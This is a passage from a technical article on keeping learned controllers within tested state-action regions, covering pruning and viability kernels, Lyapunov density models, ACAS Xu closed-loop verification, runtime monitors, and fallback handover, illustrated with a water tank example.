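*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) applies the same procedure to two simple models of running, in which a leg acts as a spring and the controller chooses the angle at which it lands. Heim and Spröwitz calculated the result of every state-action pair on an 800 by 800 grid, removed the pairs that led to an immediate fall, and then pruned the rest. Pruning removed almost nothing except in unusual cases. This is encouraging, but they started with every pair that avoids an immediate fall, while a tested set will usually have gaps. As in the small tank, a single gap can be enough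 for pruning to remove every pair.

### Invariant sets and viability

Control engineers call a set of states control-invariant if, from each state in it, some sequence of actions keeps the plant in the set forever. Levels 2 and 3 of the tank form such a set, since the controller can close the valve at 2 and open it at 3. Kang and colleagues extend the definition to state-action combinations, which suits the restricted controller because its monitor checks combinations. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) likewise defines sets of combinations that a policy can keep to without anyone calculating its future path.

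A related idea is viability. A state is viable if some choice of actions can avoid failure forever, and the viability kernel is the set of all such states. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) attributes the concept to Aubin (1991) and approximates the kernel by a shrinking sequence of sets, much as pruning does. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses the kernel because a rule against immediate failure is not enough to prevent later failure.

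The tank's viability kernel is levels 1 to 4, because opening the valve at level 4 would still prevent failure. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with a smaller kernel. A spaceship hovers above the ground in one of five states, where state 5 is a crash and gravity is stronger near the ground. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but its thrusters are too weak to prevent a crash, so the viability kernel is only states 1 to 3.

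Pruning treats level 4 of the tank and state 4 of the spaceship the same way because neither has a tested safe action. But the tank has a safe action at level 4 that hasn't been tested, while the spaceship has none in state 4, so more testing there can't help. Engineers should therefore find out whether any action could work in such a state before running more trials.

Heim and colleagues also measure a state's safety by counting the actions that preserve viability there. In state 3 of their example, only one action does, so the controller has no room for error. The pruned tank has one remaining action at every level. If the valve sticks and the wrong action results, the tank may leave the region at once.

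### Disturbances and unseen successors

So far, each action has had exactly one next state. Suppose a surge in the inflow sometimes adds one level to the usual result. A closed valve then raises the level by one or two, and an open valve lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged. Pruning has to consider both possibilities, so it now also removes (2, closed), which can lead to level 4. Level 2 then has no actions left, so the next round removes (1, closed) and (3, open), leaving K empty.

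Testing one more combination can fix this. If (2, open) also passes, then (1, closed), (2, open) and (3, open) remain allowed, because even with a surge they lead only to levels 1, 2 and 3. The resulting controller is more cautious and opens the valve earlier.

This works only if engineers know that surges happen. Suppose a surge comes in one minute out of 1,000, and the testers try (2, closed) 300 times. They have a 74% chance of never seeing a surge. If they see none, they would keep (2, closed), and the tank would alternate between levels 2 and 3. With one step per minute, the tank would have about an even chance of reaching level 4 within a day.

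Running more trials is a slow way to gain confidence that the list of possible next states is complete. A year has 525,600 one-minute steps, so keeping the yearly risk of an unlisted next state below 1% requires a risk of about 1.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per step. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 158 million trials without an unlisted next state. Deriving the list from physics is usually better. If the inlet pipe cannot carry more than a certain flow, engineers know the largest possible surge without having to observe it.

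Some disturbances are unbounded, and then nobody can guarantee that the plant will stay in the region forever. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) counts a state as viable only if the controller can avoid failure from it at all future times with probability one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes unbounded noise, so it requires only that the system stay safe for a fixed number of steps with a stated high probability. This weaker requirement is probably more realistic for most outdoor plants.

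Sorting measurements into bands can also hide possible next states if all the trials started in the middle of a band. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), standard methods for computing viability kernels on a grid can classify unsafe states as safe. The paper proposes a method that gives a conservative estimate of the safe set at any grid resolution.

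### Exits from which the fallback can recover

The plant does not always have to stay in the tested region if the fallback controller can handle some exits. Let R be the set of states from which engineers have shown that the fallback keeps the plant safe and returns control only in a state that still has a combination in K. Pruning then keeps a combination if each possible next state either has a remaining combination or is in R.

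If the fallback reliably opens the valve at level 4, then level 4 belongs to R and (3, closed) can stay. In the tank without surges, (1, closed), (2, closed) and (3, closed) all stay, even if nobody tested (3, open). But if the fallback returns control as soon as the level is back at 3, the policy closes the valve again, and control alternates between the two every minute.

Engineers also have to update R as they prune, because a fallback that returns the plant to level 3 does not help if a later round deletes the last remaining action there.

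### Blocking an action changes which states occur

Even after successful pruning, earlier test results may no longer apply in the same way. Suppose the original policy closes the valve at levels 1 to 3 and opens it at level 4. Starting from level 1, the tank fills and then alternates between levels 3 and 4. If the monitor blocks (3, closed) and the fallback opens the valve instead, the tank alternates between levels 2 and 3.

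| Level | Share of time under the original policy | Share of time under the restricted controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | almost 0% |

The restricted controller is therefore a new policy, although nobody retrained the network. If testers ran the original policy 300 times for 1,000 minutes each, they have about 150,000 trials of (3, closed), which the monitor now blocks, but only 300 trials of (2, closed), which the plant will now go through about 263,000 times a year. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1%, or about 2,600 failures a year.

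Researchers describe how often a policy visits each combination with an occupancy measure. Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, define it as

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

which is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. The π in the symbol is important because every policy has its own occupancy measure. Weighted coverage, estimates of unseen states and failure rates per run all depend on it, so engineers have to measure them again once they have decided which actions to block. If the new trials reveal a failure and lead to another deletion, the proportions change once more. This process does end, because each deletion makes K smaller, but it may end with a very small K.

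### Lyapunov density models

Pruning requires a list of states and their successors, which nobody can write down for a plant with dozens of continuous measurements. Kang and colleagues developed Lyapunov density models in 2022 for a similar problem, keeping a learned controller close to its training data over its whole trajectory rather than for a single step.

Forbidding every action whose density P(s, a) in the data is below a threshold c fails for the same reason as an unpruned K: a common action can lead to a state in which every action is rare. Planning further ahead does not necessarily help. Kang and colleagues construct an example in which a player on a line can walk left or right, and the controller gets a higher reward for going right. Both directions are common in the data, but at the far right end the recorded player did something different each time, so every action there is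 rare. For any number of steps the controller looks ahead, the line can be made just long enough that the controller commits to going right before its planning reaches the end.

Their solution borrows from the Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving stability. It assigns each state an "energy" that a suitable controller can always keep from rising, so a plant that starts at low energy can stay there. A Lyapunov density model uses rarity in place of energy. It is a function V of state-action combinations with two properties:

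- For every combination (s, a) that leads to a state s′, there is a next action a′ with V(s′, a′) ≤ V(s, a).
- V(s, a) is at least −log P(s, a), which is large when the combination is rare.

Suppose the controller starts with a combination for which V ≤ −log c. By the first property, it can always find a next action for which this is still true. By the second, every combination along the way then has a density of at least c. The least restrictive such function is

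$$V(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \ldots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \bigl[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\bigr].$$

In other words, V gives the rarest combination that the plant will have to pass through if the controller makes the best possible choices from then on. To calculate it, Kang and colleagues start with V = −log P and repeatedly apply the update

$$V(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Bigl\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} V(s',a')\Bigr\}.$$

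The small tank shows that this is pruning for all thresholds at once. Suppose engineers have 100 one-minute records, including five of opening the valve at level 4:

| Combination | Records | Rarest combination ahead, with the best later choices |
|---|---|---|
| (1, closed) | 20 | 15 |
| (2, closed) | 30 | 15 |
| (3, closed) | 30 | 5 |
| (3, open) | 15 | 15 |
| (4, open) | 5 | 5 |

A threshold of 10 records keeps (1, closed), (2, closed) and (3, open), the same three combinations that remained after pruning. With a threshold of 20, a simple density limit would allow (1, closed), (2, closed) and (3, closed), but the Lyapunov density model allows no combinations. If the records are all clean trials, the last column also shows engineers how high they can set N, the required number of trials, before the usable region disappears.

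The guarantee assumes that the plant is deterministic, that V is correct, and that the controller always chooses an action within the threshold. In practice, a neural network has to learn V from data. Kang and colleagues prove that a limited guarantee still holds despite the resulting errors, but it weakens over time if they use a discount factor, as their main analysis does. With a factor of 0.99 and a threshold density of 10%, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 0.2%, even before accounting for other errors. They can avoid the discount for systems that settle within a limited number of steps.

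How much of the data survives pruning depends on how people collected it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a system that spirals outwards unless a controller corrects it. The region in which the system could stay at high data density was tiny when the data came from random actions centred on zero, but kept most of its original size when the data came from a noisy controller that held the system steady. Engineers who build K from complete runs of a stabilising controller should therefore lose less to pruning than those who pick combinations from a grid.

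Kang and colleagues tested the Lyapunov density model in simulations of a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient whose blood glucose the controller had to regulate. The controller planned its actions with a model learned from fixed records. They compared the Lyapunov density model with a simple density limit, a limit on the disagreement between several learned models, and no limit, training each version five times. In all three tasks, the controller earned the highest typical reward with the Lyapunov density model and rarely succeeded with no limit.

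With a low threshold the hopper fell over, with a medium one it hopped to its goal, and with a high one it stood still. Standing still kept it near the data, so an engineer who looked only at the failure rate would have chosen a controller that never reached the goal.

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, applied a similar idea to controllers that receive only camera images. Their filter uses a learned function that is positive near safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere. It changes the controller's command only as much as needed to keep the function from becoming negative. They tested it on a robot crossing a room with an obstacle and on a car in a corridor, using simple controllers that headed straight for the goal or straight ahead.

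| Share of time in collision or out of bounds | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Castañeda and colleagues' filter | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Density limit, strictest setting | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Limit on disagreement between models, best setting | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new filter, because the density limit had no fallback. When it permitted none of the 200 actions it tried, the simple controller's command went through unchanged, which may explain some of the collisions. Castañeda and colleagues also acknowledge that their filter does not guarantee the system stays near the data, because training enforces the conditions only at individual points.

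Han and colleagues try to avoid retraining. Their method uses a trained controller to generate several possible futures, selects the one whose rarest state-action combination is least rare, and gives part of it back to the controller as an example to follow. On 12 simulated navigation tasks, this reduced one controller's average safety cost from 1.18 to 0.90, where 1 is the permitted limit, with almost no change in reward. The cost still exceeded the limit in three tasks, and in one of those it had risen.

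Han and colleagues explain that a method that ignores safety costs can still improve safety because the expert demonstrations in their data are mostly in safe regions. When the data came from a mediocre hopping controller, every run failed with or without their method. Engineers using these methods to restrict a controller should therefore apply them to state-action combinations that passed safety tests, not to all recorded data.

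### Collision avoidance in closed loop

The best-known example of a controller whose individual outputs looked reasonable is ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Each second it gives one of five commands: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". The original design looks up the command in tables that take up more than two gigabytes (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*). Researchers compressed an early version into 45 neural networks totaling about three megabytes. These networks imitate the tables and did not learn by trial and error, but they act in the same kind of loop as a reinforcement learning policy.

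For years, most researchers checked properties of a single output, such as the requirement to turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists ten such properties, four of which apply to all 45 networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate the second property, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses that property as a benchmark.

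Passing them would not have been enough. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. A turn may be the right kind of command and still come too late, or the next command may undo it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the complete loop of networks and aircraft was safe. They made the system's task easy by assuming perfect sensors, immediate execution of every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

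They searched backwards from collisions, which they defined as states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other horizontally. They divided these states into about 1.27 million groups and calculated where the aircraft in each group could have been one second earlier. They rounded these earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, ran the networks on the rounded values, and kept only the cases in which the networks would have given the command that led to the collision. Then they went back another second. If no earlier state remained, that group was safe. If the search reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

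Rounding might have created false alarms, so Bak and Tran replayed each path with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and searched again. They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute.

In one encounter, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. A check that the networks command a turn would still pass. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different numbers as inputs to a network. No check of a single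 output could have detected how that switch affected the path.

Random simulation rarely found such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the fastest aircraft that the system steered into a collision was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 882. These figures are not accident rates, because the simulations gave very unusual speeds the same weight as all other permitted speeds. The networks were also a compressed early prototype, so the result does not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe.

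Researchers have proved closed-loop safety for simpler or narrower cases. Julian and Kochenderfer proved it for two smaller systems of their own, and their method could account for pilot delay and sensor error. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a method for networks that command climbs and descents. The method takes 47 to 300 seconds to either prove safety for unlimited time or list every counterexample.

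Bak and Tran also looked for a part of the operating range in which the rounded version of their system is safe. They proved it safe at aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second but found another collision at 964. They suggest that rounding the inputs in actual use could make certification easier, because the networks would then behave like a large table. A monitor could in principle confine the networks to the speeds the proof covers, but hardly any unmanned aircraft flies as fast as 1,000 feet per second (about 680 miles per hour).

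## Detecting the boundary and handing over control

Before each command reaches the plant, the restricted controller's monitor must determine whether the state and the proposed action together lie inside the tested region. This is harder than comparing an aircraft's speed with two limits, which is about the easiest check a monitor can perform.

Adelard sorts monitors by what they check. An environment monitor checks the network's inputs, a behaviour monitor checks its outputs, and a health monitor checks its internal values for signs of uncertainty. A monitor that looks up (s, a) in K combines the first two, since it needs both the tank's state and the proposed valve setting. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes a monitor that ignores the network's output and intervenes only if the plant's state approaches its limits. This gives the network the most freedom,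 but it works only if the plant changes slowly. It would also allow untested valve settings, so it cannot enforce the restriction on its own.

### How a monitor recognises a tested combination

The simplest monitor uses a table of tested combinations. It sorts the level and inflow into bands, adds the proposed valve setting, and checks whether the table has a matching row. The table needs only one row per tested combination, so even for the chiller, with its 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> cells, it would be no longer than the list of tests. A correctly programmed lookup always identifies whether a combination is in the table, but a faulty sensor can give it the wrong state, and a valve that has become partly blocked since the tests can make the tank behave differently.

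If the sensors report exact values instead of bands, the monitor can measure the distance to the nearest tested combination:

$$\min_i d(x, x_i) \le r.$$

Here x is the proposed combination, the x<sub>i</sub> are the tested ones, and r is the radius that the tests justify, such as the earlier m/L. The result depends heavily on how engineers define the distance d. In a plant with 50 measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1, a harmless state might differ from a tested one by 0.08 in every measurement. The ordinary straight-line distance between them is then √50 × 0.08 ≈ 0.57. If a pump loses half its flow and only that measurement changes, by 0.5, the distance is 0.5. A radius large enough to permit the harmless state therefore also permits the failing pump. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving important measurements more weight, but they have to know which ones are important.

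A density monitor estimates how common a combination is among the tested ones and blocks it if the estimate is below a threshold. The estimate can be badly wrong. If half the tests took place near 60 cm and half near 140 cm, a single bell curve fitted to the levels will peak at 100 cm, where there were no tests. More flexible estimates avoid this mistake, but when each combination includes dozens of measurements, nobody can plot the estimate to check for other mistakes. As with Lyapunov density models, the data should contain only trials that passed.

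Another method is to train several networks on the same records, each from a different random start, to predict what the plant will do next. Their predictions are usually close where there are plenty of records and may differ elsewhere, so the monitor blocks a combination if the predictions are too far apart. But networks with the same design and data can make the same mistake. If all the tests took place at levels below 150 cm, five networks may all predict a smooth trend above 150 cm and fail to predict the effect of a pump that starts at 160 cm.

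Bennett and colleagues use disagreement in a way that allows a proof. They start with a set of candidate safety rules, each of which labels every combination safe or unsafe, and keep those that match all the labels D collected so far. If V(D) is the set of remaining candidates, the states in which the safety of action a is uncertain are

$$RD^{a}(D) = \{s : f(s,a) \ne f'(s,a) \text{ for some } f, f' \in V(D)\}.$$

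The label is certain everywhere else, provided the true rule was among the original candidates. For the tank, the candidates might all have the form "setting 4 is safe up to a certain level". If setting 4 passed at 120 cm and failed at 170 cm, the remaining candidates give different labels only between those two levels. But suppose a second inlet makes setting 4 unsafe between 85 and 95 cm. None of the candidates allows for this, so they all wrongly label setting 4 safe at 90 cm.

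SMARLA predicts danger instead of detecting unfamiliarity. Zolfagharian (2024) describes it in the thesis *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*. Like STARLA, a test method from the same thesis, it groups similar states by the policy's Q-values, which estimate the return that will follow each action, and uses a model trained on earlier runs. During operation, SMARLA tracks which groups a run passes through and predicts the probability of a safety violation. Zolfagharian tested it on a pole on a cart, a car in a valley and simulated highway driving. The alarm could go off when the predicted probability, or either end of its confidence interval, reached a threshold of 25%, 50% or 75%. Using the upper end gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

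Errors in the policy's own estimates carry over to any monitor that relies on them. Policies do badly in rarely visited states because their Q-values there are too high, as Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*. SMARLA's inputs may therefore look most reassuring in the states where a warning matters most. SMARLA also needs examples of violations to learn from, and a good policy produces few.

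Relying heavily on density, disagreement or Q-values to define the boundary would be unwise. In the robot experiment by Castañeda and colleagues, limiting disagreement between models hardly reduced collisions, and even the density limit left far too many collisions for most plants. Part of the difficulty, according to Adelard, is that the range of inputs on which a network works correctly depends partly on its training data, so nobody has written down that range for a monitor to check inputs against. Adelard adds that some networks may behave in such complex ways that only another AI system could monitor them. Engineers would then have to justify the monitor as well as the controller.

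A sensible arrangement lets only the lookup, or a distance check with a justified radius, permit an action. The other detectors can be useful if they can only block actions, because a mistake by one of them then causes an unnecessary handover but cannot let an untested combination through.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor makes a miss when it lets an untested combination through and a false alarm when it blocks a tested one. Suppose the tank's controller makes one decision a minute, 1 in 1,000 of the policy's proposals is untested, and the monitor misses 5% of those. The expected number of misses per day is

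$$1{,}440 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.072,$$

or about one every 14 days. A monitor that catches 95% of untested proposals therefore still lets an untested valve setting through about 26 times a year without anyone noticing. Most of these settings will probably do no harm. If one in a hundred floods the tank, there will be a flood about every four years.

False alarms can far outnumber justified interventions because the controller almost always proposes tested combinations. If the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of these, the fallback controller takes over unnecessarily about 14 times a day, compared with 1.4 justified takeovers.

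One miss every 14 days is an average, and misses are likely to come in groups. A half-hour storm may produce 30 untested proposals in a row. If the monitor misses the first because the inflow sensor is wrong, it will probably miss the other 29 for the same reason. The tank could go more than a year without a miss and then spend half an hour under untested control.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied the trade-off between the two errors on a simulated six-rotor drone. The drone had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace, and random winds pushed it out in about a quarter of the flights. The fallback switched off the rotors and opened a parachute. This was safe, but it ended the mission even when the alarm was false.

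Lazarus and colleagues' baseline monitor opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a chosen distance of the edge of the box. They compared it with a switch trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the box and a smaller, adjustable penalty for opening the parachute. They reduced the simulator's more than 250 variables to nine, describing the distance to the edge, the drone's speed, the wind, and whether the parachute was already open. They limited the switch to a weighted sum of these variables so that people could verify it. Across settings, the trained switch consistently achieved a better balance than the baseline between staying inside the box and avoiding unnecessary parachute openings.

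A distance threshold treats a drone flying along the edge the same as one flying towards it, while the trained switch could take speed and wind into account. Similarly, a tank monitor that includes how fast the water is rising should raise fewer false alarms for the same number of misses. However, that rate then becomes part of the state, so the tests have to cover it too.

### What happens to a blocked action

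The restricted controller has so far handed every blocked decision to the fallback. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of three ways to keep a policy to permitted actions:

- Action replacement discards the blocked action and uses another permitted one, either from a fallback controller or chosen at random.
- Action projection uses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.
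- Action masking removes the forbidden actions beforehand, so the policy chooses only among the permitted ones.

Suppose that in some state the tests permit valve settings 3, 4 and 5, and the policy assigns probabilities of 5%, 50%, 15%, 20% and 10% to settings 1 to 5. Without a restriction, it would choose setting 2. Replacement by the fallback controller opens the valve fully, at setting 5. Projection gives setting 3, the nearest permitted one. Masking removes settings 1 and 2 and rescales the rest:

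$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{permitted}} \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

Settings 3, 4 and 5 now have probabilities of 33%, 44% and 22%, and the controller chooses setting 4.

Projection and masking offer a choice only in states with at least two permitted actions. If engineers tested only the frozen policy, there is no permitted action to project a blocked proposal onto, so they would have to test other valve settings too. The nearest permitted action may also be a poor choice. When the water in a tank is rising, setting 3 may be closer to the policy's proposal than setting 5, but it drains less water.

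Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that moved in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms with ten random starts each. All three prevented every safety violation, while the unrestricted policies still committed some after training had settled. On the drone, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than the other two. Penalizing each intervention during training improved the results further, raising them above the average of the unrestricted policies.

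This comparison only partly applies to a frozen policy. The policies in the experiment learned while the safety mechanism was active, so they could adapt to it. The main comparison also used random safe actions to replace blocked ones. Krasowski and colleagues calculated the safe region from a model of each plant instead of from tests. Their masking method for continuous actions required the permitted actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

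The practical problems they found with projection are more relevant. Small numerical errors sometimes left the program without a permitted solution, so it needed a fallback anyway. Projection also tends to choose actions at the edge of what is safe, and after several of these in a row, hardly any safe actions may remain. Replacing the action with one from a tested fallback controller avoids both problems and takes the same computing time however many actions there are, so it seems the best default for the restricted controller.

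### Blending the two controllers

A handover need not be all or nothing. Tian and colleagues average the commands of a safe controller and a learning policy:

$$a(s) = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}(s) + \bigl(1-\beta(s)\bigr)\,a_{\text{policy}}(s).$$

The weight β(s) starts close to 1 in every state, so the safe controller has almost full control. As training continues, a small network lowers the weight wherever the policy is expected to do better based on the Q-values. The safe controller uses an approximate model of the plant to plan several steps ahead and stay within the safety limits.

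Tian and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, repeating each five times, and counted failures in the first 100 training runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in an average of 19 runs when controlling blood glucose with insulin, 59 when controlling it with two hormones, 99 when running a chemical reactor and 94 when balancing a pole on a cart. The blended controller never failed, and it eventually outperformed the safe controller.

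The safe controller also never failed, so its model was good enough for these tasks. When Tian and colleagues made the simulated patient increasingly different from the model, failures appeared once two of the patient's parameters had fallen to three-eighths of their assumed values or less. They traced all these failures to the safe controller, so blending needs a reliable fallback as much as switching does.

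They also prove that the blended controller's expected return differs from the safe controller's by at most the product of the policy's weight, 1 − β(s), the difference between the two commands, and a constant that grows with the number of states. The tank has 200 states and a discount factor of 0.9. If changing the valve by one setting alters the probability of any next state by at most 0.1, and the two commands differ by one setting, the bound is useful only when the policy's weight is below about 1%. The bound also applies only to reward, so it does not guarantee safety.

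A more basic drawback of blending for the restricted controller is that the average of two tested commands may itself be untested. If the policy proposes valve setting 2 and the fallback proposes setting 4, equal weights give setting 3. In a vehicle, this can be dangerous. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers straight into it. Engineers who use blending must therefore place the monitor after it, to check the combined command.

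The weight is not a reliable measure of familiarity either, because the network that produces it does not count visits to a state. Frequently visited states influence the network's training more, so the weight tends to stay high in other states, but it is not guaranteed to be high in a state that never occurred during training.

### Checking the plant as well as the action

The membership tests cannot detect a valve that has become blocked since the trials unless a sensor reveals it. A further monitor could compare the plant's latest behaviour with what was expected. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, build this check into a method called justified speculative control. The method starts from a mathematical model of the plant and a computer-checked proof that certain actions are safe in that model. One monitor permits only the actions that the proof covers.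 Another checks whether the model allows the last action to have taken the plant from its previous state to its current one.

While the plant behaves as modelled, the controller chooses among actions proven safe. If the plant deviates from the model, the proof no longer applies, and the basic version lets the controller try any action. A variant called JSCQ instead rewards the controller for steering back towards states where the model is accurate.

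Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. They trained each controller for 100,000 steps and tested it from 12,848 starting states. In some experiments, the simulator had a 5% chance of suddenly shifting the car's position in a way the model did not allow.

| Controller | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed successfully |
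|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified speculative control, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary learning, position errors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| Justified speculative control, position errors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The method prevented almost all crashes, but mostly because the car fell behind, and the car followed successfully from fewer than 4% of the starting states. The evidence that steering back to the modelled region helps is weak. When the chance of a position error was 50%, JSCQ reduced the number of crashes from 41 to 34, a difference small enough to be luck. When the chance was 5%, crashes fell from 3 to 2.

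Checking for model failure would be very useful, although the restricted controller should not respond to a failure by allowing every action. Suppose that in the tests, setting 4 always lowered the water by 2 to 4 cm in a minute from a particular state. If the level now falls by only half a centimetre, the monitor can stop relying on K, hand over to the fallback and alert an operator. The check can only detect a failure after an action has been taken, so the safety margin must allow for one bad step.

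### What the fallback controller must be able to do

Winther and Fredriksen set out three claims that engineers have to support if an existing controller serves as the fallback and no separate safety system protects the plant:

- The monitor detects that the plant has left its defined bounds and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The existing controller can then avoid an unsafe state.
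- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the existing controller to fail.

If the plant has an independent safety system, as many nuclear plants do, they see the monitor mainly as a way to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. Without one, they think the approach depends on how quickly the plant can change.

Transferring control before anything unsafe happens may still be too late. The spaceship in state 4, for example, has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that looking further ahead does not solve this. A monitor that looks ten steps ahead will still permit a fatal move if the failure happens eleven steps later.

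One remedy is to check each action against a recoverable set R, which contains no unsafe states and which the plant cannot leave while the safe controller acts. The untrusted controller may take an action only if every state it could lead to is in R, so a plant that starts in R is never unsafe. An action can be in K and still fail this requirement, unless engineers have made K closed under the dynamics or checked the states the plant can enter when it leaves K.

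The rule can be too cautious. In one example, the untrusted controller moves the plant out of R and brings it back on the next step. It could safely keep control forever, but the rule never lets it act. Miller and colleagues therefore trained a switch by reinforcement learning, with a very large penalty for unsafe states. In simulations of vehicles following a leader, the switch caused no collisions and often increased the use of the untrusted controller by more than 50%, although the older method allowed more use in two of the five scenarios. Their safety proof requires the best possible switch, which training a network does not guarantee, so the more cautious rule is easier to justify for the restricted controller.

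For a slow plant, engineers can estimate the required margin with simple arithmetic. If the water can rise by 3 cm a minute, the monitor acts once a minute, the valve takes two minutes to open, and the level sensor may be wrong by 2 cm, the handover must take place at least

$$3 \times (1 + 2) + 2 = 11 \text{ cm}$$

below the rim. This assumes that the open valve can drain water faster than it enters. If the fallback is an operator who needs another ten minutes to respond, the margin grows to 41 cm. Adelard expects most AI systems to hand over to people, because a conventional program that could do the same task would probably have replaced the AI already. The tank's fallback has an easier task than the policy, however. It has to keep the water within its limits but need not do so efficiently.

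A long record of safe operation does not prove that an existing controller can serve as the fallback. That record covers states the controller itself produced, but as the fallback it must take over from whatever state the policy leaves the plant in, perhaps with a high water level and a closed valve. The controller and the policy may also depend on the same equipment, so a blocked valve or a faulty level sensor can cause both to fail. Engineers can protect against these faults by adding a second sensor and a separate drain.

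Repeated switching can cause harm even if both controllers are safe alone. Imagine two connected tanks whose levels are wrong by x and y. In each step, the policy corrects the second tank but turns its error into one twice as large in the first, so (x, y) becomes (2y, 0). The fallback does the reverse and produces (0, 2x). Either controller alone removes all errors within two steps. If they alternate, starting with the fallback, the errors grow without limit:

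$$(1,0) \to (0,2) \to (4,0) \to (0,8) \to \cdots$$

Engineers can prevent this by requiring the fallback to keep control for a minimum time and to return it only once the system is well inside the tested region. For the tank, the fallback might take over in level band 19 and keep control until the water is down to band 15. The delay also reduces wear on the valve. The drone's parachute is the extreme case, because it never returns control. Such a one-way switch is easy to analyse and suits a plant that can run for hours under the fallback until an operator resets it.

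### A plan for verifying the boundary

In the earlier test campaign, the policy passed in level bands 3 to 18 and inflow bands 1 to 9. Of these 144 tested states, 32 border an untested one, and 34 untested states border a tested one. Engineers could verify this boundary in five stages:

1. Present the monitor with combinations just inside and just outside the boundary, including tested states with untested valve settings. Most of this can take place on a test bench, without moving any water.
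2. Repeat the trials with faulty readings: a sensor stuck at its last value, a constant error, random noise, a delay and no signal at all.
3. Calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, each with an upper confidence bound.
4. Start the fallback controller from every state in which it may have to take over, with the valve where the policy might have left it and the water still rising.
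5. Run the complete system through repeated handovers in both directions, and check that the plant settles down.

The first stage should concentrate on the boundary because most exits begin there. Suppose the monitor catches every combination far outside the boundary but misses half of those just outside it. If only a tenth of the trials are near the boundary, the measured miss rate is 5%. The miss rate in operation could be close to 50%, because the policy usually reaches combinations just outside the boundary first. Engineers should also include larger jumps if the inflow can change by several bands within a minute.

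The main weakness of a table lookup is that it depends on sensor readings, which may be wrong. If the level sensor sticks at band 12, the monitor will keep finding tested combinations while the tank fills. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require verified measurements with errors inside known limits. The monitor can then be set to permit an action only if it has passed in every state compatible with the readings. If both readings may be wrong by one band, this rule leaves at most 112 of the 144 states. It also requires more tests, because the same valve setting must have passed in the neighbouring states, where the policy might normally choose a different one.

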